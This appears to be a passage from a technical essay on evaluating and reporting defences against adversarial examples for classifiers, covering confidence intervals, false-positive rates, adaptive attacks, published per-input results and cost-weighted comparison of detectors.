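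Averaging over eleven attacks on the same 100 images doesn't give the precision of 1,100 separate images, because an image that is easy to defend against one attack may be easy to defend against the others. Even with 1,100 separate images, the difference between XEnsemble's average of 97.1% and NIC's 98.0% wouldn't be clear, because their confidence intervals would overlap (95.9% to 97.9% for XEnsemble and 97.0% to 98.7% for NIC).

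Wei and Liu used 100 images because some attacks are slow. The slowest took 795 seconds per ImageNet image on their machine, or about 22 hours for the whole set. At that speed, 1,100 images would take ten days.

Benign images don't have this problem, since nobody has to attack them. They also need the larger sample, because any error in BFP is multiplied by the large number of benign inputs in service. If the three-copy ensemble's BFP of 3% comes from four images out of 139, as the published accuracies suggest, its interval runs from 1.1% to 7.2%. The 297 false alarms in the last example could be as few as about 110 or as many as about 710. To show with 95% confidence that BFP is below 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 correctly classified benign inputs with no false alarms.

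These intervals describe only how results might vary if someone repeated the same test on new images. They do not account for a better attack.

### What to publish

The simplest way to report all eight counts is to publish a file with one line for each input under each attack. Each line should give the right answer, the undefended model's answer, the defended system's answer with its detector switched off, the suspicion score, and whether the system flagged the input. Altered inputs should be linked to their originals so that readers can see which failures overlap. If the system votes, the tie-breaking rule should also be stated. For an agent, the file should record separately whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's goal did.

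With this file, readers could calculate most of the figures in the first table and try other thresholds without rerunning the detector. Releasing the code would also help. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they examined because the designers had not released their code, even when asked.

A fair report compares detectors at the same benign false-positive rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest 1%, which would do as a common setting but may still be too high for a service that sees few attacks. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches every attack would raise about 100 false alarms at this rate for each attack it caught.

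Published results at other settings can sometimes give a rough comparison. Axelsson notes that a detector can reach any point on a straight line between two of its settings by choosing between them at random. On ImageNet, the 2019 detector with a threshold of 1.693 catches 80.6% of attacks at a BFP of 3.6%. If it ignored one flag in six at random, its BFP would fall to 3%, the same as the ensemble's, and it would catch 67% of attacks. Raising the threshold should do better than ignoring flags at random, but it can't catch more than the original 80.6%. At a common BFP of 3%, the ensemble's lead in DSR is therefore between three and 16 points.

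The same method shows how little the detector gains from its lowest threshold. At 1.5 it catches 84.3% of attacks with a BFP of 10%, and at 0.5 it catches 96.6% with a BFP of 59%. If an operator kept the threshold at 1.5 and flagged some of the remaining images at random until BFP reached 59%, the system would flag about 93% of attacks. Random flagging would therefore supply more than eight of the 12 points gained by lowering the threshold.

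Defences that repair are better matched on their total loss of right answers than on BFP. This loss is the undefended model's accuracy on benign inputs minus B1/B. It covers both the benign inputs that are wrongly flagged and those that a repair step spoils, while BFP misses the spoiled ones.

A fair report gives the result for each attack and puts the worst case beside the mean. The three-copy ensemble scores only 53% against the fast gradient sign attack, which cannot be seen from its average. On SST2, RAPID's repaired accuracy is between 82% and 88% against three attacks that were not used to train its detector, but 65% against a fourth, CLARE. The mean of the four is 79%, which is below the first three results and well above the fourth. The report should also give the share of inputs that the defence handles under every attack.

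Carlini and Wagner advise against testing only with the fast gradient sign or JSMA attacks, since most detectors that catch these fail against stronger attacks. They also recommend testing on more than MNIST. Of the detectors they examined, the one that worked best on MNIST was completely ineffective on CIFAR-10.

One of the detectors Carlini and Wagner tested switches off random parts of the classifier and measures how much its answers vary. On MNIST, it caught 96% of simple attacks with fewer than 1% false positives, and 75% of C&W attacks. The detector still caught 60% of the images from their first adaptive attack, which they designed to evade it. They then changed the attack so that it had to fool several randomly altered copies of the classifier at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt could truthfully have reported 60% detection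 "under adaptive attack", so a fair report should explain how the attack works, what the attacker knows, and which other attacks the evaluator tried.

A fair report should also give the size of the change the attacker needed, because a defence that always fails may still make attacks harder. In the same test, the average change to an MNIST digit rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people would notice it. Wei and Liu's results are less encouraging, because an attacker who knew all of XEnsemble's models could defeat it every time with changes only about 30% to 65% larger than those needed to fool the undefended classifier.

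### A single figure with stated weights

Operators with all of these results must still choose one defence and one threshold. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma in network security, where acting on every alarm is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. If one defence lets fewer attacks through and another raises fewer false alarms, the operator can't rank them without deciding how much each problem matters.

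This is the best argument for a single figure. DSR already contains such a decision, because it gives false alarms on benign inputs a weight of zero. A cost-weighted score makes the weights visible. For example, let each flag cost 1, for the time someone spends checking it, and let each attack that gets through cost $W$. The cost is then

$$\text{cost} = W \times \text{attacks that get through} + \text{number of flags}.$$

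The table applies this to the 10,000 inputs from before, of which 100 are adversarial. Its figures are based on the published rates as reported and the assumption that every attack outside the ensemble's PSR and TSR gets through. The table leaves out wrong answers on benign inputs because the published rates aren't enough to calculate them.

| Defence | Attacks that get through | Flags | Cost if W = 100 | Cost if W = 1,000 |
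|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-copy ensemble | 16.5 | 308 | 1,958 | 16,808 |
| Detector, threshold 0.5 | 3.4 | 5,938 | 6,278 | 9,338 |
| Detector, threshold 1.5 | 15.7 | 1,074 | 2,644 | 16,774 |
| Detector, threshold 1.693 | 19.4 | 437 | 2,377 | 19,837 |

If a successful attack is as bad as 100 flags, the ensemble ranks best and the detector with a threshold of 0.5 ranks worst. If it is as bad as 1,000 flags, that detector ranks best by far. The ensemble and the detector rank equally when $W$ is about 430. An operator may find it easier to say whether a successful attack is worse than 430 flags than to choose an exact value for $W$.

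Some comparisons don't depend on $W$. For example, the ensemble lets through fewer attacks and raises fewer flags than the detector with a threshold of 1.693, so it is better however much harm a successful attack does.

The break-even point depends on how common attacks are. If 10% of inputs are adversarial, the detector with a threshold of 0.5 beats the ensemble once $W$ is above about 45. If only 0.1% are adversarial, $W$ has to be above about 4,300. Anyone publishing a score should therefore also state the attack rate they assumed and the weight they gave each kind of error.

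Wei and Liu state the weights in their detection error, which counts the share of out-of-distribution inputs missed and the share of ordinary inputs flagged equally. If both mistakes are equally serious, these weights suit a service in which half of all inputs are out of distribution. With equal weights, XEnsemble would still beat its nearest rival on the TinyImageNet pictures when its flags on ordinary images are included. But with weights of 1% on the share missed and 99% on the share flagged, XEnsemble's error would be 0.056 and the rival's 0.050. XEnsemble has the lower error only if more than about one input in five is out of distribution.

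Using weights like these means assuming that the thousandth flag is no more of a burden than the first, which is unlikely if staff can check only a limited number. Suppose they can check 500 of the 10,000 inputs. They could check all 308 of the ensemble's flags, but only 500 of the detector's 5,938. If they picked those 500 at random, they would find about eight attacks. Keeping the remaining flagged inputs blocked would leave about 5,350 ordinary users without an answer, and releasing them would let nearly 90 attacks through.
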